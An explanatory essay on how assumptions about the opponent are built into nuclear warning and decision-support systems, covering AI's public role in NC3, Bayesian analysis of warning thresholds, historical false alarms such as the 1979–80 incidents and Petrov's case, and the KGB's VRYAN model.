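# Models of the Adversary in Nuclear Decision-Support Systems and How They Are Validated

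## What nuclear decision-support systems do and where a model of the opponent enters

Nuclear decision-support systems are the software and procedures that turn data about a possible nuclear threat into assessments, forecasts and options for a human decision-maker. They are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide, and give orders about nuclear forces. Every such system contains an adversary model, which is an assumption, written down or not, about what an opponent wants, believes, is preparing or will do in response. The model is obvious in a war game where one team plays Russia, but a numerical threshold that separates a routine missile launch from a possible attack is also an adversary model, because whoever chose it needed a view of how the opponent would begin a war.

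American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises, by some estimates, more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank). US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, divides the work into Detect, Decide and Direct. Its commander at the time described this scheme to the Senate in *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025). He also wrote that US deterrence strategies reflect "our best understanding of [potential adversaries'] decision-making and perceptions", which acknowledges that the strategies depend on a model of the opponent.

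### One launch, from sensor to leader

When an infrared satellite detects a burst of heat over an opponent's territory, signal-processing software compares the data with the signature of a missile launch, and radars calibrated to the signatures of ballistic missiles look for the same object. Most of this is physics, but the designers had to decide which objects to look for, and that required assumptions about how the opponent would attack. Cotton lists several Russian projects that depart from the usual assumptions, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater vehicle that may carry a nuclear warhead, and an intercontinental missile with a future capability for fractional orbital bombardment, in which a warhead briefly enters orbit and can approach from an unexpected direction. A network tuned to ordinary ballistic arcs may be worse at detecting and tracking these weapons. How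 much that matters depends on whether Russia would open a war with them.

Saltini and colleagues describe software at the next stage, the warning centre, that classifies detections automatically and raises an alert when the data cross a preset threshold. In US practice, two independent sensor systems must agree first. Officers at command centres such as the National Military Command Center then check the alert against other sources. At this point they have tactical warning, meaning evidence that an attack is already under way. The threshold depends partly on engineering, but it must also allow for how often the opponent launches missiles for other reasons. Cotton notes that North Korea routinely conducts flight tests and training launches, so a rule that treated every North Korean launch as an attack would give a false alarm with each test. Any less sensitive rule depends on a belief about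 how many missiles a real attack would involve, where they would come from and where they would be heading.

Software then calculates each missile's trajectory, point of impact and time remaining. The American system for this, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), merges the sensor feeds and characterises the threat, while analysts and their tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether the alert is genuine. A track shows where a missile is going but not why someone fired it, and often not what it carries, since some delivery systems can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a threat.

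Much of that context is strategic warning, which is evidence that an opponent is preparing or intending to attack. Analysts use the term "indicators" for observable events that provide such evidence, such as bombers dispersing to remote airfields or leaders moving to shelters. Saltini and colleagues also apply "strategic warning" to launch detection, which hides the difference between seeing an attack and expecting one. An officer who has read for three weeks that the opponent is mobilising will take the same radar track more seriously than one who has read no such reports. How much weight he gives those reports reflects an assumption about how this opponent behaves before a war.

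If the attack looks real, or might be, planning software lays out responses. Saltini and colleagues mention programs at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, that present options with their consequences, and simulation tools for trying out "what-if" scenarios. The consequences of a nuclear option depend heavily on what the opponent does next. After a limited strike, he might stop, answer in kind or fire everything he has left, and a program can display a consequence only if someone has specified which response to assume. The primer also describes software that re-ranks targets as intelligence arrives, partly by their strategic importance. A ranking meant to deter has to reflect what the opponent would most hate to lose.

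The leader makes the final decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) points out that the leader may have only minutes if the state means to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, but days or weeks in other crises. In a longer crisis, advisers can argue about the opponent, send him messages and wait for a reply. A leader with only minutes has to rely on his own beliefs and the assessment in front of him, with hardly any means of checking either. He must also guess how the opponent will interpret his orders. For example, sending bombers into the air to signal resolve works only if the other side recognises the signal and doesn't mistake it for the first stage of a strike.

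Even the links that carry orders can depend on an assumption about the opponent. Saltini and colleagues write that designers have built some NC3 components to treat a loss of communication as evidence of attack. This makes sense against an opponent who strikes command posts first, but much less sense if a broken cable is the more likely cause.

### Capability and intention

Claims about capability concern what an opponent could do with his forces, while claims about intention concern what he means to do with them. Cotton makes both. He reports that China has more than 600 deliverable nuclear warheads and has built 320 missile silos across its west. These counts carry some error, which more and better imagery reduces. He also writes that China "likely aims" to make plutonium for weapons in its fast breeder reactors, which Beijing describes as peaceful, and that Russia "may intend" to place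 a nuclear weapon in orbit. A photograph of a reactor cannot show what the plutonium is for, so the analyst infers the purpose from behaviour, official statements and a theory of what the state wants. The same reactor can be consistent with more than one such theory.

Intentions also change faster than capabilities. A leader can change his mind in an afternoon, and early in a crisis there may be no intention to discover because he has not decided what to do. A planner who considers only capability and assumes the opponent will do the worst he can is still making an assumption about intention, one that is dangerous to get wrong in a crisis.

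### Where the assumptions sit

In almost all real systems, the model of the adversary will be built into other components rather than labelled as such. A warning threshold depends on assumptions about how an attack would begin and how often harmless events resemble it. An indicator list, or an index that combines many indicators into one score, reflects assumptions about what the opponent does before he attacks and how much each sign should count. In a game-theoretic model, the payoffs, which are the numbers assigned to each outcome, represent what the opponent wants and fears. Decision rules of the form "if we do this, he will do that" fix his reactions in advance. A machine-learning model learns whatever patterns are in its training data, and the past cases in those data include no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. A language model learns from enormous quantities of text, including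 what people have written about the opponent, and can produce a fluent forecast without stating any assumptions.

An outsider can find and dispute the assumption more easily in some of these places than in others. An officer can look up a threshold and ask who chose it, but nobody can read a language model's assumptions about Russia directly from its parameters. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that security planners have historically favoured systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. Transparency helps people find errors, though a fully transparent rule can still be wrong about the opponent.

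Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that its model represents the real world well enough for the intended use. Consider a hypothetical rule that raises the alert level when an opponent sends more than half of its missile submarines to sea. Testers can easily verify the rule by entering 40 per cent, then 60 per cent, and checking the output. To validate it, they would need to know how often this opponent sends most of its submarines to sea before a nuclear attack and how often it does so for an exercise. Years of observation can provide the figure for exercises, but the opponent has never launched a nuclear attack, so there are no data for the other figure. Trajectory software is much easier to validate because developers can compare the predicted and actual points of impact after every test launch.

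Shanahan says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises and war games are crucial but insufficient. Strategic Command sponsors two war games a year on political and military decision-making, which Cotton describes as part of a wider programme that includes a "reactive nuclear-armed adversary". But the reactions in such a game come from people who play or script the opponent the way they think he would behave.

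### What is publicly known about AI in these systems

States classify much of the information in this field, and the public account is mostly American. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the main function of several subsystems and "connected the dots" on where AI is, or could be, in use. It helps to keep these inferences separate from the documented cases.

According to Mishra and Reiner, missile-warning systems use rule-based AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules, to identify launches and trajectories and pass them to human operators for validation. At NORAD, a system named Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation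 Unit, Agahi adds, has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify threats. As described, the two systems already in service identify what is in the air and where it is heading, and neither description mentions an estimate of the opponent's intentions.

Saltini and colleagues go further and consider it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated into NC3. They partly base this on arrangements by OpenAI and Anthropic for US nuclear-weapons laboratories or their parent agencies to test language models. This is weak evidence about NC3, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run warning centres. For one naval data link, Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that the contractor never mentions AI. They infer from the link's technical requirements and official statements about modernisation that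 it probably uses AI.

Cotton described official policy to the Senate. His command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and will keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Mishra and Reiner see a marked change since the Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, which did not mention AI. Yet in September 2025 Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This appears to conflict with Cotton's reference to "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based programs and so find AI in nuclear systems decades ago, while Shanahan appears to mean newer machine learning.

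By 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written on AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They told War on the Rocks that some work continued, such as on NC3 cybersecurity, but that the department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Later official remarks do not clearly contradict them. Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, named NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI among the Pentagon's simultaneous tasks, but the remark does not show how far the modernisation involves AI. Scharre and Depp's judgement is reassuring only about the formal nuclear systems, because assessments of an opponent's intentions come from intelligence analysis, where the Pentagon is adopting AI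 quickly.

### Human control and what it leaves open

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted that people must control the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France promised in a 2022 working paper to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan observes that the text does not mention AI. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). These are political statements without treaty force.

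The nuclear-armed states have been less willing to support commitments that others draft for them. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Three of the states that voted no had promised human control in 2022, but their promise covers actions critical to a decision, whereas the resolution covers the systems as a whole. A year later 75 states called for full human control at the review conference of the treaty that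 bans nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to a Telugu-language report, ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

Even if every state kept these promises to the letter, and no machine could act without a president's order, the president could still decide freely on a false premise. An aide might tell him that the indicators point to an attack. That warning might depend on an index whose weights an analyst chose ten years ago, a program that discarded some sensor tracks as noise, and perhaps a language model's summary of intelligence reports. If the weights are wrong, the warning may be wrong too. The American, British and French pledge does cover "informing" decisions, but an analyst who approves the output counts as human involvement and may not have examined the assumption behind it.

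Shanahan worries most about this indirect influence. Leaders may not know that AI in an adjacent intelligence system has shaped their picture of events, and people under stress tend to trust machines too much. He wants explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. The president would then know that a model was involved, but not whether its representation of the opponent is sound. The same doubt would apply to a paper index kept by clerks. Because there may be no time in a real crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, as Shanahan warns, someone has to examine the model of the opponent beforehand.

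## Warning thresholds and the prior belief that an attack is likely

A warning threshold is the easiest adversary model to analyze because it consists of a few probabilities. When a sensor raises an alarm, the officer on duty wants to know the probability of an attack given the alarm, but the sensor's makers can only tell him the probability of an alarm given an attack. Calculating the first from the second with Bayes' rule also requires a figure that no sensor supplies, the prior, which is the probability he gave to an attack before the alarm.

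### From an alarm to a probability

Let A stand for an attack and S for the signal. The probability that both occur is P(A) × P(S given A), and it is equally P(S) × P(A given S), so

P(A given S) = P(S given A) × P(A) / P(S)

The same equation holds for "no attack", again with P(S) below the line. Dividing one by the other removes P(S) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(A given S) / P(no A given S) = [P(S given A) / P(S given no A)] × [P(A) / P(no A)]

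The left side is the odds of an attack after the signal, and the last bracket is the odds before it. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the signal is during an attack than without one.

Suppose a sensor detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.001, or 950. In quiet times an officer might put the chance of an attack at one in a million. An alarm multiplies his odds by 950, which brings the probability to about 0.1 per cent, so the alarm is almost certainly false. In a crisis he might start from one in a thousand, and the same alarm then brings the probability to about 49 per cent. The sensor performs identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the officer's prior belief.

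Both the prior and the false-alarm rate need a unit of time, which such examples tend to omit. If the sensor makes a fresh judgement every ten minutes, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 53 false alarms a year, which is close to American experience. In a Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 "missile display conferences" in 1979, at which US command posts evaluated possible threats to North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980. These figures cover the whole network and exclude 3,703 routine conferences about other events and changes to the sensors. At ten-minute intervals, a prior of one in a million means about a 5 per cent chance of attack in a year, and one in a thousand means about 13 per cent in a day. An officer who put the danger in a crisis at 1 per cent a day would start from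 a prior of about one in 14,000, and an alarm would raise his estimate of the probability of attack to 6 per cent rather than 49 per cent.

Nobody can look up the prior, because no attack has happened. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) treats probability as a degree of belief, warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" when the evidence is thin, and asks how to handle uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. That uncertainty can change the result greatly. Suppose an officer mostly trusts his peacetime prior of one in a million but sees one chance in ten that he has misread the opponent and the true figure is one in a thousand. His overall prior is then about one in 10,000, and an alarm raises it to about 9 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if he had started from one in a million. Nearly all of the 9 per cent comes from the higher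 figure, even though he thinks that figure is unlikely to be right.

Doubt about the equipment has the opposite effect. If the officer in a crisis thinks there is a one in ten chance that the sensor's false-alarm rate is really 1 per cent, the sensor's likelihood ratio falls from 950 to 500, and the probability he gives to an attack falls from 49 per cent to 33. Most staffs probably have reason to fear both that they have underestimated the opponent, which should make them take an alarm more seriously, and that they have overestimated their sensors, which should make them take it less seriously.

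### Two sensors and what they may share

Warning systems check weak alarms against other evidence. Hart and Goldwater call the American pairing of infrared satellites with ground radars "dual phenomenology". Designers rely on two different physical effects because something that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor, such as a natural source of heat, is unlikely to cause one in a radar as well.

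If the sensors err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two of the hypothetical sensors give a combined ratio of 950 × 950, or 902,500, which raises the peacetime officer's estimate of the probability of an attack to about 47 per cent and the crisis officer's to about 99.9 per cent. Independence means that, when there is no attack, a false alarm on one sensor does not make a false alarm on the other more likely. A fault in a computer that handles both feeds would break this condition. The next table keeps each sensor's false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent and varies the share of false alarms that come from a cause that triggers both sensors.

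| False alarms with a shared cause | Likelihood ratio of a double alarm | Probability of attack, prior one in a million | Probability of attack, prior one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 902,500 | 47% | 99.9% |
| 1% | about 82,000 | 8% | 98.8% |
| 10% | about 9,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| All | about 900 | 0.09% | 47% |

If the sensors share one false alarm in a hundred, the peacetime probability of an attack given two alarms falls from 47 per cent to 8. If they share one in ten and the officer assumes the false alarms are independent, he overestimates the probability of an attack about fiftyfold. If they share every false alarm, the second sensor does not help, and requiring two alarms is slightly worse than using a single sensor because it misses more real attacks.

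The network of 1980 had such a shared path. Most of the sensors, including the northern radars that would track intercontinental missiles, sent their data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the results. The exceptions were the satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for submarine missiles. They sent their data directly to all four major command posts as well as through NORAD, so the other posts could check NORAD's version of a submarine attack against the raw data.

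Confirmation also takes time. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia might launch in response to a false alarm. In its *Appendix and Supplement*, the most likely American decision time for an intercontinental attack is about 20 minutes if leaders act on one family of sensors and about 15 if they wait for both. For a submarine-launched missile, leaders have about three minutes with one family and almost none with both. The model also assumes that operators resolve a false alarm in about 3.5 minutes on average, and that the chance of it remaining unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). On those assumptions, about 0.3 per cent of false alarms about intercontinental missiles would be unresolved after 20 minutes, compared with about 40 per cent of those about submarine-launched missiles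 after three. Staff can therefore usually wait for confirmation, but they must be ready to decide without it if they expect the opponent to open with missiles from submarines near the coast.

### Intelligence as a substitute for a sensor

The American requirement for two independent sensors, which Saltini and colleagues describe as current practice, used to be looser. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an authority on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified "a high-confidence assessment". So in a crisis, intelligence that the opponent was preparing for war could replace the second sensor.

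By Bayes' rule, with the invented figures, alarms from two sensors in peacetime give a 47 per cent probability of attack. An alarm from one sensor in a crisis gives 49 per cent if the intelligence raises the odds of an attack about a thousandfold, and on that assumption it is sound to use intelligence in place of a second sensor. If the intelligence raises the odds only tenfold, because this opponent often mobilises and threatens without attacking, one alarm brings the probability to about 0.9 per cent, and the command reports high confidence in an attack that is almost certainly not happening. No data exist to settle which factor is right, and the analysts may also have counted the same evidence twice.

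Blair reported that NORAD took the threat of sabotage so seriously that it also treated an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a positive sign of attack. If a sensor is out of action 1 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons, and an opponent would disable it in half of all attacks, an outage has a likelihood ratio of about 50. If the opponent would leave the sensor alone, the ratio is 1 and the outage is not evidence for or against an attack.

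Russian practice seems to have been similar. Barrett and colleagues cite descriptions in which satellite data may matter less in a crisis and operators can send a "missile attack" signal based on radar data alone, though with somewhat stricter criteria for identifying targets. Both sides thus required less confirmation when a false alarm was most dangerous. This follows from Bayes' rule if the crisis prior is right, but the outcome then depends heavily on that prior.

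### The threshold for acting

How probable must an attack be before someone acts? Let p be the probability of an attack, C_fa the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss the cost of not acting on a real attack, each measured against what the right choice would have brought. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_fa, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_miss. Acting is better when

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

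If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the warning threshold is a 50 per cent probability of attack. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 90 per cent if a false alarm is nine times as bad.

Each possible action has its own threshold. During the false alarms of June 1980 the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers, ordered its crews to start their engines. If losing the bombers on the ground would be 10,000 times as bad as starting them needlessly, the threshold is 0.01 per cent, and the probability of attack after even one peacetime alarm exceeds it. Hart and Goldwater call the order "a prudent step", and under that assumption they are right. Launching missiles has a much higher threshold, because launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If that were 99 times as bad as failing to launch under a real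 attack, the threshold would be 99 per cent. A single alarm could raise the probability of attack to that level only if the prior were above 9 per cent. Two independent alarms could do so from a prior of about one in 9,000, so the assumption of independence matters a great deal.

The value of C_miss depends largely on a model of the opponent. Launching doesn't stop warheads already on their way, so a leader who waits mainly risks losing the forces and command links that the attack destroys, and with them the ability to retaliate. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) trace the American policy of keeping a launch-under-attack option, adopted in 1979, to fears that thousands of Soviet missiles would destroy the land-based Minuteman force and its command posts in a surprise attack. They also cite simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive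 a first strike, and another analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads per target after the strike than before, since many Russian silos would be empty. If a false launch and a missed attack each do 100 units of harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. If enough forces survive to reduce the harm from a missed attack to 1 unit, the threshold is 99 per cent.

These survival estimates depend on how many warheads the opponent uses and where he aims them. Missiles may survive in their silos while the president and his communications do not, so a planner who expects a strike on the leadership will set C_miss much higher than one who expects a strike on silos. The two planners can agree on the probability that an alarm is real and still recommend opposite actions.

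C_fa also includes the opponent's reactions. Engines starting and command aircraft taking off may look to the opponent like preparations for an attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on the American false alarms, reports that journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to a US alert and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed US defence official could only hope that the Soviet side had equally good safeguards.

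A leader can sometimes wait or act in part, but the formula allows only acting or doing nothing. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) model an analyst who must decide whether to alert her superior now or watch for further signals. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compare four response policies, including launch under attack and launch only after impact, and make the choice depend partly on how reliable the warning is. Falcone and colleagues favour "decide under attack", an idea of the retired admiral James Winnefeld, in which the president orders a delayed strike that he can cancel if the warning proves false. This reduces the harm from both a false alarm and waiting. They acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack across several systems and then cut communications, so that nobody could cancel the order.

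### Five missiles, or one

A threshold can also depend on how large an attack the staff expects. On 26 September 1983, during a Soviet war scare, a satellite warning system reported five American missiles to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. He later said he judged the alarm false partly because nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. No radar confirmed the launches, and no missiles arrived.

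His reasoning fits into Bayes' rule as a second likelihood ratio, for the number of missiles on the screen. Suppose that half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer, but only one real attack in 200 would start with so few. Seeing five then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.005/0.5, or 0.01. For the invented sensor in a crisis, the probability of an attack drops from 49 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If the officer instead believes that a quarter of attacks would start with a limited strike, perhaps against a few command posts, the factor becomes 0.25/0.5 and the probability is 32 per cent. If he also thinks that an opponent willing to make limited strikes is twice as likely to attack at all, the probability returns to about 49 per cent.

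The fact that the alarm was false does little to support Petrov's premise. With a peacetime prior of one in a million, an officer who thought limited strikes quite plausible would still have put the chance of an attack at about 0.05 per cent, and would also have correctly judged the alarm false. The premise becomes decisive only in a deep crisis, and nobody has tested it in one. An opponent could also exploit it. Falcone and colleagues warn that a nuclear peer might use false data to hide incoming missiles from a warning system. A massive attack could then look like a small one.

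In 1995 Russian officers took a single apparent missile seriously. On 25 January their radars picked up a scientific rocket from Norway that at first looked like a Trident missile launched from a submarine. A historical case study from Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, describes it as a meteorological rocket that Russia briefly considered a possible US nuclear attack. Barrett and colleagues rate the incident as more serious than Petrov's. In their reading, it was roughly equivalent to an American missile attack conference, the stage at which the president takes part, and Russian leaders decided against a counterattack. The usual explanation for the alarm is that Russian planners feared a lone missile whose warhead would explode at high altitude and blind their radars before the main attack. In that scenario, the radars would show only one missile in the first minutes. By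 the usual account, the alarm ended when tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Petrov's test would have failed on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed a mass raid. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display.

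People write such simulations to resemble the attack they expect. Checking whether the display looked like a real Soviet attack therefore meant comparing the staff's model of the opponent with a copy of itself, and a match was almost no evidence that the attack was real. To expose the error, staff had to check sensors that the test software had not affected. In an account by Robert Gates, later CIA director, President Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski heard first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. He was about to telephone the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive places this call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June fault inserted twos into rows of zeros, which would fit the figure of 2,200 but not 250.

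NORAD never established exactly what went wrong in November. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate site to test software away from the live warning system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

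The June 1980 alarms did not resemble the attack that officers expected. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and after another interval the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the posts were receiving different pictures, and the display did not follow the logical sequence that officers would expect from a launch. Only the third reason depended on a model of how the Soviet Union would attack.

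The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was randomly changing some zeros to twos. Engineers reproduced the fault on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and added a display of what it was sending out. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had previously been required to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, but was now told to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first under most conditions. These were sensible repairs for the known faults, but GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

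Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. The question deserves more attention than it got, because if officers dismiss incoherent displays, an opponent who knows this has a reason to cause some before attacking.

In two other incidents, the sensors detected real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar detected a spent rocket body that was close to falling out of orbit and misidentified it as a missile launch. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one included possible impact points in the United States. The launches were real, but it was unclear where that missile was going and why. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the false alarms of these years could have been far more dangerous during a Soviet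 missile test or a serious political confrontation. The Kuril launches took place less than twelve weeks before the chip failure.

Each of these incidents reached the threat assessment conference, the middle of the three American stages of alarm, which brings in senior officers. Hart and Goldwater count four such conferences in 1979 and 1980, the last of them on 3 June. GAO adds one on 6 June, but a White House memorandum of that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that officers contained the alarm below that level. No missile attack conference, the highest stage, had ever been held. If two false alarms a year led to a threat assessment conference and the annual chance of a real attack were 1 per cent, about one such conference in 200 would concern a real attack.

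### Estimating the risk of a mistaken launch

Barrett and colleagues turn this sequence into a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine for a system to fail. A false alarm has to reach the middle stage and then the top stage, and a leader has to respond by launching. In a crisis, an unresolved lower-level alarm may be enough to prompt a launch. They assign a range to each rate and probability and draw from those ranges 10,000 times. The preprint gives a mean annual probability of 2 per cent that the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm. The median is 0.9 per cent, and the 90 per cent interval is 0.02 to 7 per cent. The published version differs significantly from the preprint.

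Crises account for roughly half of this risk, although they are rare in the model. Its inputs imply, on average, one crisis of about three weeks every 37 years or so, or about 14 hours of crisis per year. An hour in a crisis therefore carries about 600 times the risk of an ordinary hour. Assuming that no leader would ever launch in calm times lowers the mean to 1 per cent.

The least certain input is the probability that a leader would launch. To Barrett and colleagues, only one false alarm, the Norwegian rocket, seemed to have reached the point where a leader considered launching, and he didn't. They combine that single case with an initial assumption that all probabilities of launching are equally likely, which gives an average chance of one in three that a leader in calm times would launch on the next such alarm. For a crisis they have no cases, so they let the probability range evenly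 from 0 to 1, with an average of one half. They acknowledge that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious here. Both averages mainly reflect a lack of evidence, yet they feed directly into the final estimate.

One of the model's policy results depends less on them. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues assume that the number of false alarms would stay the same. The risk would fall because both countries would have more time to resolve false alarms once neither had to assume an attack from close range.

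Barrett and colleagues check their estimate in two ways. First, they compare it with that of Martin Hellman, who used a different approach and put the annual failure rate of deterrence from all causes at about 1 per cent, close to their median. But they took their probability of a crisis partly from Hellman, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Second, they compare the model with the historical record. With no such war in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, a statistical test at the 95 per cent level rejects only estimates above 8 per cent a year. The record is hardly any help in choosing between lower estimates. If the true risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of 37 years without a mistaken launch would be 47 per cent, and if it were 0.02 per cent, the chance would be 99 per cent. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower risk is only about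 two, even though the two risks differ by a factor of a hundred.

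## The KGB's computer model of an American first strike

From 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, reportedly ran a computer model meant to show when an American attack was becoming likely. Sensors can't supply this prior probability of an attack. Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), an originally top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advised the White House on intelligence. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. For the Soviet side it relied partly on defectors such as Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had spied for Britain. The US government declassified the report in 2015 but blacked out many passages, including some about the model.

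### The index and its scale

The KGB named the program VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It had developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s to track the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without such a model. The Board describes a database of about 40,000 weighted elements and a special KGB unit of about 200 people who entered new data. The State Planning Committee contributed secret figures on the budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

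The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it had decisive overall superiority. They fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. They considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, though 70 was desirable, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the program put Soviet power at 45.

If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board's report also contains the claim that the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but censors removed the words identifying its source. The Board found no apparent link between the model and any operational plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the results. It could not say how far the model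 influenced the Politburo's thinking. The last known figure is 45, so nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have responded to one below 40.

The claim does fit Soviet doctrine. According to the Board, Soviet military writers consistently held that the side that launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage. A leader who believed the doctrine and the model's premise would have taken a score of 39 as both a warning of an American attack and a reason to strike first.

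### Power taken as a sign of intention

The score was a ratio. If S is Soviet power and U is American power, each added up from its weighted elements, then

V = 100 × S / U

and V can fall only if S falls relative to U. Suppose American power on this measure grew 2 per cent a year faster than Soviet power. The score would drop from 60 to 45 in about fourteen and a half years, and from 45 to 40 in about six more. No American leader would need to have changed his mind about anything. A run of bad Soviet harvests would push the score in the same direction, so the KGB's warning of an American attack could have come from failures on Soviet farms.

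Only the premise linked a low score to a likely attack. Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, suggested another interpretation. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's collection of translated documents from the KGB and the Stasi (the East German security ministry), discusses the record of this conversation.

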